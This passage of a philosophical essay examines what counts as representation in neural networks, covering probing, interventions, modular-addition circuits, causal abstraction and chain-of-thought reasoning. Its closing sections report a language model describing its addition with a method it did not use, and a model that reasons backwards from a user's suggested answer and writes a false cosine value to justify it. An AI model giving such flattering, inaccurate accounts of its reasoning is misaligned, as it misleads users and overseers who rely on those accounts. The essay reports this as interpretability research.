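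Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed a stricter usage and ways to test for it. She divides a network at some layer. The upstream part turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into the output. The activations are therefore exterior to each part and interior to the whole network. They represent a property Z, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, if they meet three criteria:

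1. **Information.** The activations carry information about Z.
2. **Use.** The network uses this information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** An activation vector could, at least in principle, be wrong about Z.

Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, and does not claim that they settle every case.

Researchers test for information by *probing*. They run many sentences through the network, record the activation vector for each, and label each sentence as singular or plural. They then train a second, usually much smaller network, the *probe*, to predict the label from the vector, and test it on sentences it has not seen. The probe's average loss on these new sentences, L, measures how poorly it predicts their labels. The activations carry at least H(Z) − L bits of Shannon information about Z, where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z. If half the sentences are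 singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.1 bit means the activations carry at least 0.9 bit about number.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with theories on which to represent something is to carry information about it. It argues that, on these theories, nothing special prevents a language model from representing the world. Its example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using a probe, researchers can work out from the network's activations which discs lie on which squares. But a firing pin also carries information about a trigger, so a successful probe does not meet Ramsey's objection.

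To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers need an *intervention*, which changes the activations but not the input. Harding's example is BERT, a language model that fills gaps in sentences. BERT prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". If this is because it represents the man as singular, removing the information about grammatical number from the activations should make the two verbs about equally likely.

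Nobody knows how the downstream layers use the information, so removing what one probe detects may leave intact what those layers use. Harding therefore requires the intervention to reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. She suggests counting only probes that take weighted sums and are no larger than necessary, but she regards the full list as an open problem. The intervention must also preserve other information, such as which noun is the subject, or the verb may change for the wrong reason.

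Researchers intervened on Othello-GPT in a similar way. They changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and the network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work found that a simpler probe succeeds if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Interpreting the same state as a colour means switching between black and white on alternate turns, just as the odd reading of the multiplier's register depended on the context.

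The third criterion concerns error. For Harding, an activation vector is incorrect if the downstream layers, using it in the usual way, treat the input as having a property it lacks. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. She could check this by changing the activations to mark the word as a noun and seeing whether BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical.

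### Relative to a system or to a task?

Harding defines all three criteria for a particular task. Yetman thinks this is a mistake and offers four jointly sufficient conditions instead. On his account, a state R of a system S represents z if R carries information about z, S can exploit that information, doing so enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z, and R plays a causal role in that behaviour.

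Yetman compares a representation to a map of Toronto. The map explains how he gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how he gets between any other two places in the city. If we say that he has a map only relative to the first trip, we can no longer explain the others.

Both philosophers make representation relative to a system, but they disagree about whether it is also relative to one of the system's capacities, the third ingredient of a frame. Yetman is right that one state can help with many tasks, but a network may use a noun's grammatical number to choose a verb form and ignore it when judging whether a film review is favourable. Neither fact depends on the researcher's interests, because they don't affect whether removing the number changes the verb.

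Yetman also drops the criterion of possible error, on the grounds that error need not lead to failure. A driver who stays on Toronto's highways will do as well with a map that is wrong about everything else as with a perfect map. But the criterion requires only that a state can be wrong, and this map is wrong about the side streets. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also calls the criterion redundant, though only for identifying beliefs.

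Leaving error out makes it harder to exclude relays. The firing pin seems to meet all four of Yetman's conditions, unless "exploit" means more than he explains.

### Adding on a circle

Researchers have worked out the whole calculation for a few networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that does addition modulo 113. The count starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

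They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those sums right but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it got nearly all the others right too.

The trained network places numbers on a circle. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the *frequency*. For inputs a and b, the network works as follows:

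1. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same with b.
2. It combines the two points using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching rule for sines. This adds the angles.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

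The main network in the study used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is a turn of about 44.6°. The number 3 lies at 133.8° and 4 at 178.4°, and the two angles add up to 312.2°, where 7 lies. But eight steps make almost a full turn, so 15 lies only about 3° away from 7. The other frequencies tell the two apart:

| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
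|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

(The table gives the five frequencies equal weight, which the real network does only roughly.)

Several findings support this account. Nanda and colleagues found that the predicted sines and cosines of a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations along the directions that the last layer reads. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

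The network therefore has sub-tasks that nobody would have called natural parts of addition. It turns numbers into angles, adds the angles and compares the result with each possible answer. By Ramsey's argument, the states that pass between these steps are interior representations, but it is less certain what they stand for. Because 113 is prime, no two sums share a point on any of these circles, so the state for 312.2° occurs exactly when the sum is 7. We can read that state as the angle or as the number, as we could with the logarithm machine.

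The network's method of addition also changed during training. Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised the training sums, then developed the mechanism that uses circles, and finally removed what it had memorised, so for part of the training it worked both as a look-up table and as an adder. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents the case as evidence about how networks learn algorithms.

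Yetman uses the same contrast to decide whether language models only retrieve stored answers. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. After training on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, Othello-GPT still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on games from the full range. Yetman considers such tests suggestive but not conclusive.

Another network may add modulo 113 in a different way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms, and that some simple networks use far more frequencies than transformers do. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how two-layer networks come to use circles. It compares the process to a lottery won, roughly, by the frequencies that start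 training with an advantage.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, calculates a more familiar sum. They first trained a substitute for part of the network that produces nearly the same results with many more units. Few of these units are active at once, which makes it easier to see what each one responds to. The researchers then gave the model "36+59=" and followed the calculation to the answer, 95.

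Researchers found that the network computed 36 + 59 along two paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "about 92". The other used only the last digits. One unit on this path responded to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9, and it promoted answers ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The unit for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that contained no sums. In one passage, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of a scientific journal appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. This supports Yetman's point about generality, because the same state served two tasks that look different.

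In a transformer, a mechanism called *attention* determines how much each position in the text draws on every earlier position. The researchers recorded these proportions when the model ran normally and kept them constant in the tracing. They could therefore show what information travelled from "36" to the place where the answer appeared, but not why the model drew on that position. They also had to treat any difference between the substitute and the original model as unexplained.

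The model calculates its own attention, which is therefore interior to the model, but the tracing holds attention fixed and so treats it like an input. This may matter little for 36 + 59. In the network that adds modulo 113, however, attention helps combine a with b, so holding it fixed would mean assuming part of what the method was supposed to explain.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. The arithmetic was correct, but it poorly described the two paths Claude had used. Claude may have learned to describe addition from people's explanations and to do it from examples.

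### When every algorithm fits

The addition studies worked from the network to the algorithm. In *causal abstraction*, a researcher first proposes an algorithm, then tests whether the network's internal states function as the algorithm's intermediate results.

Suppose the task is to look at four objects and say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in this respect: either both pairs match, or neither does. The proposed algorithm first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The test has four steps:

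1. Give the network a first input, A A B C. The left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "no".
2. Give it a second input, D E F F, and record the activations that supposedly stand for "the left pair does not match".
3. Run the first input again, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm predicts. It now has two pairs that do not match, so the answer should change to "yes".

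The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer. The test resembles raising the total in the multiplier's register, except that the new value comes from another run of the same network.

The researcher also has to specify which aspect of the activations stands for the left pair. An *alignment map* does this by rearranging the activations into new variables, which she can swap and then convert back. The simplest map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable belongs to particular units. A linear map works like a rotation, so a variable can be spread across many units. A non-linear map can be as complicated as a neural network.

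Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any map, any algorithm fits any network that meets five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, and every layer must preserve all the information about the input. For each possible output, every layer must have a state that leads to it. The order of the algorithm's steps must fit the network, and the network must perform the task correctly. This holds because some map can extract any intermediate result from a layer that preserves the whole input. If the layer also has a state that leads to each output, the map can write back whatever state produces the answer the algorithm predicts.

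Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. They used the four-object task and a small three-layer network. The fit to the two-step algorithm became much worse in the third layer with linear maps, but non-linear maps gave a nearly perfect fit in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

The next experiments used language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Only the models with at least 160 million weights learned to do this. Yet with non-linear maps, the proposed algorithm fit untrained models of every size perfectly. In the largest model, only the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's progress in training.

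A powerful alignment map itself performs the computation that is attributed to the network, just as someone who reads Cummins's adding machine as a multiplier does the multiplying. Cummins had no exact rule against such readings, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't say in general how complex a map should be allowed to be. They do report that the map's accuracy was low on test sentences containing names that were not in its training data. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Harding argued in 2025 that questions about implementing a computation should be tied to generalisation and prediction in this way.

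Ramsey's distinction gives another way to rule out the untrained models. They can't complete the sentences about Juana and Kristi, so they lack the ability that their inner states would have to explain, however well a map makes those states fit an algorithm. But the distinction doesn't help us choose between two algorithms that both fit a network that can perform the task.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) study that second problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A machine can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. It can also check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

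The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers found 85 *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they searched for places in the network that fitted them perfectly and found 159, including some for each algorithm.

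Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These explanations all concern the same system, with the same boundary and task, so the choice of frame cannot account for their disagreement. But the totals probably overstate how far the explanations conflict. Adding a useless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. A network may also contain two separate mechanisms for XOR, in which case both descriptions are true.

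The conflict is more serious when two interpretations of the same units can't both be right. Méloux and colleagues did not count interpretations that merely swapped 0 and 1, so many of the 535.8 interpretations must differ in how they group a unit's values into digits. Shagrir's gate had two such groupings, and the bell and the sprinkler valve determined which one applied. In the XOR network, the next layer need not respond to values as two groups. If its response varies smoothly across all values, logic gates may be the wrong way to describe the network, and a description in terms of the weights would be more accurate.

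Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic solution, which is to accept an explanation if it lets us predict and control the network. They mention an earlier dispute in which critics warned that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway. Defenders of the intervention method replied, in part, that its explanations were still useful for prediction and control. If usefulness is enough, which inner state we call a representation may depend on what we want to predict. Méloux and colleagues also suggest a stricter standard, which requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. This would exclude a circuit that works alone but that the full network does not rely on.

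### Words that return as inputs

Language models can also do their intermediate work in writing. A model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each pass through the network takes all the text so far as input and produces the next token, which the system adds to the text before the next pass. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning this way before they answer.

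When a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" on its way to 95, the token "15" is an output of one pass and part of the input to the next. It is an exterior representation for a theory of a single pass, but an interior one for a theory of the whole loop from question to answer, like the 6 in the multiplier's register or a bearing that one sailor calls out to another. Ramsey did not have this case in mind, and applying his distinction to it goes beyond his argument, but his premises seem to fit. The loop converts a question about numbers into an answer about numbers, and if it does so by adding 6 and 9, the result of that sub-task has to stand for a number.

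As with the multiplier, the theory may be false. Later passes might ignore the "15" and calculate the sum by the two paths that Anthropic found. The extra tokens might also help without meaning anything. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to solve certain problems with a row of dots in place of written reasoning. The same networks failed when they had to answer immediately. The dots were inside the loop but stood for nothing. They helped because each one gave the network another place to do hidden calculations.

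We can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing the text. If we replace "15" with "16" and the model ends with 96, it used the number. If it corrects the mistake instead, it read the number but did not rely on it. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers showed that the models relied heavily on what they had written in some tasks and made little use of it in others.

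In a 2025 study, Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy tested how individual sentences in a model's solutions to mathematics problems affected what followed. They had the model start again many times from just before a given sentence, then compared its final answers when it kept the original sentence and when it wrote one with a different meaning. On average, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation. In another test, they prevented later passes from attending to a sentence and measured how the following text changed.

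In one problem, a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each base-16 digit becomes four binary digits, except that the first 6 becomes 110, without a leading zero. The model was on course to answer 20, which counts that zero, until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal and check. That sentence reports no intermediate result. It works more like an instruction, which the model carried out in later passes.

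The 2025 tracing at Anthropic included a case in which the model reasoned backwards from the user's answer. The user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and added that he had worked it out himself and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, that five times 0.8 is 4, and that the answer was 4. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755 and the correct answer is 3. The researchers found that the model had got 0.8 by working out what number times five would give 4.

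The 0.8 is false as a statement about the cosine, even though no part of the network was calculating one. Its content comes from the notation, like that of "045" in the ship's log, and not from the process that produced it. Tracing the 0.8 back to its source does not show whether the model used it afterwards, because the model could have copied the 4 in the next line directly from the user. Changing 0.8 to 0.6 before the model continues would help show whether it uses the number. If the next line then gives 3, the written number is serving as an intermediate result. If it still gives 4, the loop reached its answer without the 0.8, although the 0.8 can still mislead anyone who reads the text.
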